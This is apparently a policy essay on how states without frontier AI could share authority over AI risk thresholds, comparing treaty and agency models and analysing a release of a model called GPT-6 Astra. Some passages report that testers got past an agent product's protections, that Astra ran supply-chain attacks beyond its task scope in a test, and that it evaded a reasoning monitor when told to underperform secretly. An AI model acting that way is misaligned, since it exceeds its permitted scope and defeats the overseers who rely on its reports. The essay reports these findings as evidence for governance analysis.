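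When governments disagree about whether a project is dangerous enough for the convention to apply, the state at risk can put the question to three experts. Each government appoints one, and those two choose a third, who presides. Romania did this in 2004 over a shipping canal that Ukraine was building through the Danube delta. In 2006 the experts unanimously concluded that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border, but by then the canal's first section had been open for almost two years. A similar panel could decide whether an AI model had crossed a threshold, as long as it had access to the model and finished in weeks.

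A narrower duty, such as warning other countries about accidents, might win more support. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and both the United States and China belong to it. Members must report an accident at once if it could spread dangerous radiation abroad. A similar AI treaty would have required the US government to warn Australia about the agent in the Medicare portal, but only if American law had first made OpenAI tell the government.

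### Seats in the network of testers

The network of AI safety institutes makes no decisions about particular models, so it hardly needs a voting rule. Its members compare methods and run joint exercises, but each institute negotiates its own access with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. The tests can be valuable. The American institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for its user. The testers combined these flaws with another technique and got past the product's protections in about half their attempts.

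The developer still decides who may test a model. Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that no AI safety institute outside the United States received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for testing before its release. The British institute disclosed this to members of parliament. Britain spends far more on testing than the United States does, so if it can lose access, an institute in Nairobi could hardly rely on having it.

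Small countries could improve their chances by pooling their testers. Caribbean governments already do something similar for medicines through the Caribbean Regulatory System, part of the region's public health agency. It reviews drugs for countries too small to run a full regulator and relies heavily on approvals from trusted foreign authorities. A Caribbean AI institute could likewise start from British or American test results and repeat only the most important tests. Developers might also find it easier to trust one regional institute, with one set of security rules, than a dozen national ones.

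An institute that disagreed with a developer could publish its own finding, which might embarrass the company into waiting. But the institute might keep quiet for fear of losing access to the next model. Membership in the network is therefore worth much more if a law guarantees access.

### Standards that states enforce through trade

States write civil aviation safety rules together through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and each state applies them itself. ICAO's 193 members elect a Council of 36, which adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. Each standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object, so ICAO can update its rules without waiting for every member's parliament to approve them. A country that cannot meet a standard has to tell the others how its practice differs.

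The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an aeroplane, so it depends on governments, which recognise one another's safety certificates if the issuing state meets the minimum standards. From 2021 to 2023 the American regulator rated Mexico's oversight of its airlines as below ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico improved its oversight.

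*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. Each government would license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the government did this properly. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions specialised chips. The main attraction is that company secrets could stay with the home regulator, because the international auditors would mostly examine the regulator's work.

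Countries that accept another regulator's safety certificate depend on the quality of its checks, which is the main weakness of this approach. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking of the 737 MAX, and other countries relied on its certificate. After a second crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day, the European Union within two, and the United States within three. Foreign regulators were able to stop relying on the American certificate quickly, but they did so only after the two crashes had killed 346 people. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, regulators might not have a second event to learn from.

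The United States would presumably fail an audit today because it has no federal licensing of frontier models. Members would then have to ban any imports made with American AI, which could soon mean most of what they buy, and no government would do that. The coalition test from the previous section is more realistic because it certifies individual models, so a country could refuse one model without starting a trade war over everything else.

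### A conference of parties with a double majority

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its members can tighten the limit on a listed chemical without writing a new treaty. If they try to reach consensus and fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. After six months the new limit binds every member, even those that voted against it. The parties have apparently never had to vote, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise than it would in the autonomous weapons talks, where it can refuse every proposal and lose nothing.

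An AI treaty could require a double majority, with developer and non-developer states as the two groups. Suppose 150 states vote, and only the United States and China count as developers. The other 148 could supply the 100 votes needed for a two-thirds majority. But a majority of the developers would require both of them, so either one could veto any limit.

The founders could avoid this by adding states that supply the industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, to the first group. The group would then have five members, and a limit would need three of their votes to pass. Neither the United States nor China could block a limit alone, although the United States could with two allies. Membership of the groups would probably be the hardest thing to negotiate, because it largely determines who wins.

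The original protocol used a different weighting, requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of all consumption of the chemicals. A version for AI could count computing power instead, but if the United States or China had more than half of the total, that country could block any decision by itself.

The protocol's fund is at least as useful a model as its voting rule. It pays developing countries' extra costs of replacing the chemicals and has approved more than $4 billion in spending. Developing and developed countries have seven seats each on its executive committee, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority of both groups. China and India joined the protocol only after governments agreed in 1990 to create the fund. An AI fund on the same terms could pay for testing institutes and incident response teams, and developing countries would have half the seats on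 its committee. That would reduce some of the suspicion that "safety" is a way to deny them the technology.

### An agency with inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Norwegian prime minister's model for a new AI institution, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its thresholds are physical. For example, it treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, and its inspectors try to detect whether that much has gone missing.

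The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member Board of Governors decides most matters by simple majority, and no state has a veto. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, with Russia and China voting against. The Board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can still veto sanctions.

Countries gain seats on the Board through both expertise and geography. The outgoing Board designates 13 members for their advanced nuclear technology, including the leaders in regions that would otherwise have no designated member. All the agency's members then elect the other 22 for two-year terms, with seats reserved for each region, including five for Latin America and four for Africa. Every region is represented, but if all 54 African countries took equal turns in the four seats, Malawi would serve one two-year term every 27 years.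 The rest of the time, it would depend on whichever neighbours were on the Board.

The biggest problem with using the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for AI is whom it inspects. Countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian sites to offer. An AI agency with the same division would inspect Norway and Kenya thoroughly but OpenAI only with permission. It would be useful to countries without frontier AI only if it reserved its thorough, mandatory inspections for frontier developers.

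The IAEA has good methods for protecting secrets. Under "managed access", a country may cover sensitive equipment or documents as long as inspectors can still confirm what they came to check. The country may also reject individual inspectors. Inspectors of AI models could run agreed tests on the developer's own computers and leave with the scores without copying the model.

### What each institution would have changed for GPT-6 Astra

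OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra is a fair test of these institutions, because the company announced on 7 August, almost four weeks before the release, that it could not rule out the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised tests with "relevant government agencies" but did not name any. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

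OpenAI then paused some work and strengthened its safeguards. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Outsiders learned of this on 1 September from *Path to Astra*, a statement in which OpenAI also declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for a release. The statement did not mention any government that had agreed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release on 3 September, confirms that the company's leadership made the final decision. OpenAI released the model broadly but at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

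Any government could have read the August announcement. ThaiCERT (2026), Thailand's cybersecurity response team, passed on the Critical rating in a bulletin of 4 September, though Thai officials may well have known earlier. Britain knew more, because its institute tested the model before release. In a simulation with some safeguards switched off, Astra carried out complete supply chain attacks on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. Such attacks hide malicious code in software that others install. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Other countries read about this only in late September, more than three weeks after the release began.

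Suppose each institution had already existed, with the United States as a member that followed its procedures:

| Institution | What other states would have known by 3 September | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | All members: a formal notice by 7 August, then a summary of the risk and the safeguards | Asked questions, objected and received a reasoned answer |
| Network of testers | States with an institute in the tests: results such as the British ones, before release | Published a warning |
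| Standards body | All members: whether an American regulator had certified Astra | Kept an uncertified Astra off their own markets |
| Conference of parties | All members: whether Astra met the limits they had voted for earlier | Little before the release; tightened the limits at the next meeting |
| Inspection agency | The board: inspectors' reports from early August, including the restarted training run | Voted for a delay, which Washington could still have ignored |

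The notice would have added least in this case, because OpenAI had already made the news public. It would have added much more in November, when Anthropic's declaration on automated research appeared in a securities filing. The length of the reply period also matters. A three-week period starting on 7 August would have ended on 28 August, well before the release. The six-month period in the International Law Commission's articles would have run until February 2027, but Britain's institute had already tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the start of December.

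Additional testers might not have agreed with OpenAI. Its threshold concerns attacks on "hardened", or well-protected, systems. The company's own experts watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular, a security firm that also tested the model, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A panel that relied on Irregular's results might have placed Astra below the threshold, so in this case the developer may have been stricter than an outside judge.

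A standards body would have had to decide in advance how good the safeguards must be. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times gets at least one answer with a probability of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

The true figure is probably lower, because OpenAI uses filters in addition to the model's refusals and can ban suspicious users. But no government has said whether 91.5% is enough, or what the filters must add to it. The council of a standards body would have to choose the required figure, and anyone could then check the model against it.

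Of the five institutions, only the inspection agency would have looked closely at the restarted training run. The others deal mainly with releases, although a government could extend the duty to notify so that it also covers training.

All of them would have relied on tests that are becoming harder to trust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, testers told each model to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time but caught Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried this secretly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". There is no evidence that Astra has done so without instructions. Still, a finding that a model is below a threshold deserves less trust than it did a year ago, regardless of how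 many states take part in making it.

### Speed and inclusion

The most common objection to shared authority is that AI moves too fast for it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) cautions that the institute had switched off the safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, if a well-funded institute can be this wrong about the next few months, a conference that meets once a year would often set limits for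 models already on sale.

The objection is much weaker when governments vote on the threshold rather than on each model. Deciding how much danger is acceptable takes a long time, but governments need to do it only occasionally, so all of them can take part. A few specialists can then judge each model within days. The World Health Organization works roughly this way. All its members negotiate the rules on international health emergencies, and the Director-General declares an emergency on the advice of a committee. In July 2022 he declared one over mpox although the committee was divided. A vote of all the members would have taken far longer, and more of them might have had a reason to delay.

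This division has a drawback for the other states, because whoever applies a threshold has a good deal of power over what it means, especially when the wording is as loose as "many hardened real-world critical systems". If all the specialists came from American and British institutes, a broad vote on the text would give Kenya less influence than it seemed to. The members could reserve some of the specialists' places by region, publish the reasons for each finding and let a fixed number of states demand a second opinion.

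They would also have to decide what happens if the specialists do not finish in time. The release could wait until they approve it, or go ahead after, say, 21 days unless they object. Waiting for approval is safer, but it would let an underfunded or obstructive body hold up a harmless model indefinitely. A sensible compromise would require approval only at the highest level, such as OpenAI's Critical, and let developers release models below that level after the deadline unless the specialists object.

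The review need not add much delay. OpenAI took 27 days between its first announcement and the release, so a 21-day review could have run alongside its own work. But waiting would sometimes harm defenders as well as developers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledges its restrictions will prevent some legitimate work on closing security holes. A hospital whose software has a flaw that Astra could find is less safe for every week it waits for access, at least if attackers can find the flaw another way.

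### Leaks

Sharing more information with more governments makes a leak more likely. For example, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. OpenAI reported them to the maintainers and withheld the product names from the public, because attackers could use the flaws until the maintainers repaired them. If 190 governments had received the details in August, some would surely have used them for spying.

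Other states can judge a threshold without those details if they know what kind of attack the model managed, how well protected the target was, how independently the model worked and how well the safeguards held. OpenAI published most of that in the system card. The model's weights are a greater danger, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards, but testers can usually connect to the model on the company's computers without holding a copy.

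Companies already give some governments more information than others. In April 2026 OpenAI briefed members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so that they could apply for access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Graded access is fine in itself, but basing the grades on alliances is a problem. A published security standard for testers would be fairer, because a Brazilian or Kenyan institute could work towards it. It would probably also be safer than assuming that every ally can keep a secret.

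### Blocs and captured regulators

If every state has one vote, a bloc can use the institution for other purposes. A majority like the one that backed Russia's draft resolution on AI in November could, in principle, write thresholds that restrict American companies and spare Chinese ones. The double majority protects well against this because a limit needs a majority in both groups. But it would just as effectively let a government that wants no limits block all of them, as long as it can keep half of the smaller group on its side.

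Small bodies can have blocs too. American allies make up most of the institute network, and reserving seats on an agency's board for the most advanced states would favour the same few governments. Regional seats help only if their holders can vote freely, which is doubtful for a government that relies on Washington for defence or on Beijing for loans. A secret ballot would give these governments some protection, but it would also hide their votes from their own citizens.

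Companies may be the most likely to capture a technical body. They employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and a tester on a government salary may hope for a job at OpenAI. Boeing gained influence over its own certification in much the same way, because its regulator lacked the staff to check everything itself. Non-developer states could reduce the danger by paying testers well and temporarily barring them from joining companies they have tested. Both measures would be easier for an institute that several states fund jointly.

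### Starting without the United States or China

No institution can make the United States accept limits against its will, and its government has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. But it belongs to ICAO, the Montreal Protocol and the IAEA, and it helped found all three while it led the technologies they cover. It had practical reasons. American airlines needed safe airports abroad, American chemical companies wanted their competitors under the same limits, and inspections made it harder for other countries to build nuclear weapons. It might come to see AI in the same way, particularly if it worried more about a Chinese model escaping control than about foreign inspectors in California. Until then, other states can only build institutions that work without it.

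Countries without frontier AI can start testing models together now. A joint institute of, say, Kenya, Brazil and Norway could test models sold to the public, within the developers' terms of use, and download and examine the Chinese models whose weights are public without asking permission. It could then publish the results. It would miss the models that companies keep to themselves, and its results would usually come too late to influence a release. But the testing would give these governments their own evidence and the trained staff that any later institution would need.

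As a weaker first version of a duty to notify, the governments that signed the September Call for Control could promise to pass on any warning that one of them receives from a developer. The European Commission gets reports of serious incidents under the AI Act, and the British institute learns things before a model's release that Malawi would otherwise learn from the news. Confidentiality agreements with companies would limit what the governments could share, so they should make the promise before they sign the next round of agreements.

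A coalition of large markets could also set up a standards body that certifies models. The body might give some council seats to small states in exchange for adopting its test, a trade those states are in a position to ask for. American developers could comply even if their government stayed out, as foreign companies already do with EU rules.

A conference of parties is possible without the two developer states but makes less sense. The developers' half of a double majority would have no members, so the other states would in effect be voting on the standard that AI models must meet in their own markets. The Montreal Protocol guarded against missing key states by requiring at least 11 ratifications, from states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, before it could take effect. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them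 a reason to join. An AI treaty could copy both clauses, with the ratification requirement based on a share of the developers' sales instead of chemical consumption.

The inspection agency has to be set up last, because without American or Chinese consent its inspectors could visit data centres in Norway or Malaysia but not the frontier AI companies' own laboratories. Even with both superpowers in favour, the IAEA was not founded until 1957, almost four years after President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953.

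Governments may soon have a chance to propose some of this. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Most non-developer states will not attend, but they could agree beforehand on a notification period, a security standard for testers and a voting rule, and ask India, Brazil, South Africa or the African Union to propose the text.

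## Would wider participation tighten or loosen the thresholds?

Wider participation would lead to stricter limits on frontier AI only under certain conditions, even though most countries would share the danger and few would share the profits. A majority vote would tighten the limits if most of the newcomers feared a catastrophe more than they wanted cheap AI, but under a consensus rule one reluctant state could block the change. Surveys and government statements also give little reason to think that countries without frontier AI are always more cautious than those with it. Even a strict limit would barely reduce the danger if the United States and China ignored it.

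### Reasons to expect either result

In the externality model, a country wants stricter limits if it stands to lose more from riskier AI than it gains, and looser ones if it stands to gain more. Countries without frontier AI also have no race to win and no frontier company at home to protect, which gives them more reason to be cautious.

But a stricter threshold could delay the models that some of them are waiting for, or make those models more expensive if companies pass on the cost of safeguards. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told Goldberg that developing countries, after a global recession and then the setbacks of COVID-19, wanted the UN to discuss AI as a tool for development. A country that hopes to build its own models may also suspect that a limit would keep American and Chinese companies in the lead.

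Some countries could want looser limits than the developers' own governments do. An American company already profits from today's models and might accept slower progress if its competitors slowed down too, but a country with few doctors gains little from such a slowdown.

### A vote among seven states

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the voting rule. Seven states prefer risk ceilings of 5, 8, 10, 20, 40, 50 and 60, where a higher number permits more danger. The states at 40 and 50 are the developers. The state at 60 has no frontier company but wants powerful models soon. The current ceiling is 55, higher than either developer would like, because neither wants to tighten its rules alone. Each state accepts any change that brings the ceiling closer to its own preference.

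If a majority decides, the ceiling settles at the median, 20. Four states (20, 40, 50 and 60) prefer it to anything lower, and four (5, 8, 10 and 20) prefer it to anything higher. Under a consensus rule the ceiling stays where it is, because the state at 60 blocks every reduction and the other six block every increase.

The two developers could agree by themselves on a ceiling between 45 and 50. The one that prefers 50 is now five points from that preference, so it would accept a ceiling as low as just above 45, and both prefer 50 to anything higher.

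| States taking part | Rule | New ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | Majority | 20 |
| All seven | Consensus | 55 (no change) |
| The two developers | Both must agree | 45 to 50 |
| All except the state at 60 | Consensus | 45 to 50 |
| The seven, plus three more at 60 | Majority | 45 |
| The seven, plus three more at 5 | Majority | 9 |

Ten states have no single middle member, so the last two rows give the midpoint between the fifth and sixth. Three newcomers can more than double the ceiling or more than halve it, depending on what they want. Under consensus, however, extra members can only add refusals. Adding four cautious states to the two developers leaves the range unchanged, although the four could argue for its lower end. A double majority that needed both developers' votes would give the same range of 45 to 50.

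Both developers would rather keep the current 55 than accept the majority's 20, which is further from their preferences. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, points out that a state that loses a vote on a treaty can refuse to sign it, unlike a district that loses a vote in a national parliament and still has to obey the law. To get below 45, the other states would have to pay the developers to accept the lower ceiling or penalize them for staying out.

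### Breadth and depth

Political scientists use "breadth" for the number of members in an agreement and "depth" for the amount of cooperation it requires. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) is the usual source for the claim that the two conflict. Gilligan illustrates its model with eleven states lined up by how much each wants to pollute a shared sea. If all eleven vote on one common limit, they choose the level that the sixth state prefers. If only the five cleanest join, they choose the third state's level, which is much stricter. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend starting with a few committed members and admitting the others as they become more willing.

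There is some evidence that wider participation loosens an agreement's terms. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* quotes Downs and colleagues on an environmental plan for the Mediterranean, which won consensus only after negotiators removed its meaningful restrictions. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and its successor, the World Trade Organization. Their effect on trade was greatest when they had the fewest members and faded as more countries joined, until it was no longer statistically significant. That fits the theory, though the early members may have been the countries with the most trade to gain.

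Gilligan replies that the conflict arises only if every member has to adopt the same policy. In one of his examples, four states each want to emit one unit of pollution, a fifth wants to emit two, and each wants the others to emit nothing. Without a treaty, they emit six units in total. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5. Adding the fifth, more reluctant state reduces it further, to about 2.2, because the treaty lets that state cut only to 1.34 units and three of the others cut from 0.33 to 0.11 in return.

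The result depends on assumptions that only partly fit AI. Gilligan's treaty fails if any invited state refuses, so the fifth state cannot stay out and benefit from the others' cuts, although it would like to. He acknowledges this limitation. He also assumes that no state wants any of the others' pollution, which is reasonable for dirty water, but India does want American models, as long as they are safe enough.

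The bargain is harder to copy, because each of Gilligan's states cuts some of its own pollution in exchange for cuts elsewhere, and Malawi has no frontier model to hold back. For now it could offer only to keep unapproved models off its market and to refuse data centres to developers who want to escape the rules. It may have more to offer later. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written before the Bletchley summit, argues that AI abilities spread as development gets cheaper and technical knowledge circulates. Her example is AI tools for biological design, which need comparatively little computing power, so one country that failed to control them could endanger all the others.

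A threshold for catastrophic risk is also close to the single common policy that causes the problem, because Norwegians are hardly safer if Norway forbids a model and Texas allows it. But only the threshold has to be the same everywhere, and countries' duties under it can differ. States with AI developers could take on licensing and inspection, chipmaking states could report large orders, and poor states could get more time and outside money to set up their regulators.

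A common level can force members to change their own rules, even if that means relaxing them. When the European Community adopted a single external tariff, some members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken. If governments agreed on one AI threshold and allowed nothing stricter, the EU or South Korea might have to weaken their own rules. A minimum standard avoids this because any member may exceed it.

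The advice to start small is awkward for countries without frontier AI. A few enthusiastic states could integrate their economies without their neighbours, but a group made up of Norway, Kenya and Barbados would have no dangerous AI of its own to limit. The small group that could cooperate most deeply on AI is the United States and China. In the example, however, those two would set the ceiling at 45 or above, whereas including the other states' preferences would have made it much lower.

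### What the public says

The best recent international survey found more concern about AI in the United States than elsewhere, the opposite of what we would expect if the people who bear the risk without the profit were the most worried. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. It surveyed more than 28,000 people outside the United States and several thousand within it. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in the median country 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally.

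| Country | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| United States, Italy | 50% |
| Australia, Brazil, Greece | About half |
| Median of the 25 countries | 34% |
| India | 19% |
| South Korea | 16% |

The figures for the United States, Italy, India and South Korea come from Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Those for the third group come from IT-Online, which adds that people who were mainly excited were not the largest group in any country. The 25 countries surveyed did not include China. The United States, which develops frontier AI, was at the top of the list for anxiety, while India and South Korea, two middle powers that any coalition would need, were near the bottom.

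This is weak evidence about catastrophic thresholds. The question was about daily life, and a person who worries about losing a job or being fooled by a fake video may never have thought about engineered viruses. Some people with few worries may also know little about AI. Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI* notes that awareness of AI was lower in India and Kenya than in rich countries such as Japan and Germany. The interviews took place more than a year before an OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare portal, so opinion may have changed.

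Public opinion is also a poor predictor of government policy. Half of Americans are mainly concerned about AI, yet their government rejects international limits. South Koreans are among the least concerned, but their parliament has passed a law on advanced AI. Opinion and policy match better in India, where the public is relaxed and the government puts access first.

Data on whom people trust may be more useful to non-developer states. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) shows that more people trust their own country and the EU to regulate AI than trust the United States or China. Someone can be excited about AI and still not want the United States to decide how dangerous it may become. The survey supports these states' claim to a say in setting thresholds better than it supports the prediction that wider participation would tighten them.

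### What governments say

Governments without frontier AI disagree with one another at least as much as their citizens do. According to GCSP, India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance by who gets access to frontier models and on what conditions. In the same piece, GCSP argues that governments everywhere are converging on four extreme dangers: escalating cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. Both can be true, since a government may fear a pandemic and still oppose a rule that delays the next model. But most of GCSP's examples of convergence come from places with an AI industry, such as China, the UAE, South Korea and California, so they provide little evidence of how strict a limit Malawi would accept.

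A proposal to share AI more widely would probably start with more votes in the UN General Assembly than one to limit it. In November 2026, 79 states voted in committee for Russia's draft resolution in favor of wider access to AI, while the September appeal for control of frontier models had 32 supporters. The comparison is rough because voting for a resolution takes less effort than joining an appeal, and a state could support both.

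The summits' main subject moved from severe risk to access as more of the Global South took part, which seems to support the same conclusion. But the newcomers were not solely responsible for the shift. Several of them had joined the Seoul promise on thresholds, and the agenda had already broadened in Paris under a French host. No summit had adopted a limit that later participants could have loosened. The shift is a real drawback if ministers have only two days to talk, but it doesn't show how the newcomers would vote on a ceiling.

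### Strict limits and effective ones

A limit is strict if it permits little risk on paper. It is effective if the actual risk falls. The climate and nuclear agreements show how far apart the two can be:

| Agreement | Limit on paper | Response of the states that mattered most | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Phase-out of the main ozone-depleting chemicals | Joined | Nearly complete phase-out |
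| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | No test explosions | The United States, Russia and China signed but are not parties | Not in force, but no test explosion in 2025 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Binding emission cuts for rich countries | The United States stayed out and Canada withdrew | World emissions kept rising |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Efforts towards 1.5°C, with pledges that each country chooses | Joined at first | 2024 was more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times |
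| Nuclear ban, 2017 | No nuclear weapons at all | Stayed out | More usable warheads than in 2017 |

The Montreal and Paris agreements both attracted nearly every country, but only Montreal has largely solved its problem, so wide participation does not explain the difference. In Paris, wide participation produced a stricter goal but weak duties. Barrett (2015), in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*, asked whether 195 states had agreed only because the treaty required so little of them. In laboratory experiments he ran with Astrid Dannenberg, groups set a goal that was too weak for their own good, pledged less than the goal required, and then contributed less than they had pledged. If governments set AI thresholds and left each developer to decide how to meet them, developers would probably also pledge less than the thresholds required and then do less than they had pledged.

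Barrett had earlier considered Kyoto's emission limits too generous, but argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that tightening them would not by itself make a new treaty more effective. The treaty would also have to give countries a reason to join and comply. In the voting example, the ceiling in practice stays at 55 if the seven states vote for 20 and both developers ignore the result, but falls to 45 if the states settle for that number and both developers keep to it.

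The comparison is closer if one developer obeys the strict limit and the other ignores it. If each does half of the world's frontier work, the average level is (20 + 55) ÷ 2 = 37.5, which is better than 45. But customers and investors would probably move to the developer with fewer restrictions. Once its share of the work passes 71%, the average is above 45 and the looser limit is safer. If the danger comes mainly from the most reckless developer, the average is the wrong measure, and the looser limit is safer from the start.

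Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, explains why broad treaties so often achieve little. Take an example with illustrative figures in which each country that cooperates gives every country a benefit of 1, at a cost to itself of 2.5:

- With three members, each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5.
- If one leaves, the other two would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by carrying on, so they stop as well and the one that left gains nothing. The threat is believable, and all three stay.
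- A fourth country would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it gets 3 for nothing if it stays out.

The treaty therefore stops at three members, although 200 countries that all cooperated would gain 197.5 each. If the cost were 199.5, no country would gain unless all 200 took part. If any country then left, the cooperation would end, but each country would gain only 0.5 from staying. In this model, countries sustain nearly universal cooperation only when they gain little from it.

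For AI this is partly encouraging, because only a few countries would have to restrain their developers. But the countries that buy AI could still free-ride on one another's market restrictions. Barrett's model also treats all countries as identical, which is a large simplification when two of them build nearly all the dangerous systems.

He credits the Montreal Protocol's success to its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out, which Kyoto lacked. Where no such penalty is available, a weaker treaty may be the better choice. Barrett (2002) finds in *Consensus Treaties* that countries will often do better with an agreement that is "broad but shallow" than with one that is "narrow but deep". But a modest limit on AI may prevent nothing if the danger begins below it, for example if the ceiling is 45 and models become able to cause a catastrophe at 30.

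### What would tip the balance

Non-developer states can probably do more about access than about the other conditions. If the three newcomers at 60 were sure of getting useful models anyway, they might accept a ceiling of 20, and the median of all ten states would fall from 45 back to 20. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's could help bring this about. Among more than 200 environmental treaties, those that offered assistance attracted more members, while those with specific obligations, such as numerical targets, attracted fewer. Provisions for monitoring and enforcement made no clear difference. A capability threshold is a specific obligation, so governments that want many states to accept one should expect to fund assistance.

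Much of what poor countries need from AI does not require looser thresholds. A model that helps a nurse in Malawi read an X-ray does not need to be able to break into a well-protected computer system. If governments discussed these two kinds of ability separately, more of them might find that they would lose little under a strict limit. This argument would be less persuasive in India or South Korea, whose companies may want to build the most capable systems themselves.

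A serious accident would probably make strict limits more popular. The Medicare breach may already have influenced Australia's decision to sign the September appeal, though the prime minister could have planned to sign anyway. Fear after an accident can fade quickly, so governments that want strict limits would benefit from having a text ready beforehand.

The order in which states join also matters. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, but according to Gilligan they accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of the main chemicals. Nearly every other country joined later, and the members tightened the limits as membership grew. An AI agreement could begin the same way, with the states where developers are based and their largest customers.

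Leaving everyone else out of the drafting would still be risky. Adan attributes the failure of two treaties that rich countries led, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, partly to the mistrust they caused among excluded countries. Her explanation is incomplete, since both also met strong opposition at home, and the European Parliament rejected the second in 2012. But she is right that an early draft can deter countries from joining later, for instance by treating the spread of AI mainly as a threat.

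Governments could avoid much of this by letting all states debate the ceiling and adding a ratification clause like the Montreal Protocol's to make sure the states where the main developers are based join. But that clause would give the United States and China a veto over the first version, so the other states might have to start with a ceiling near 45 and a fixed date for reviewing it.
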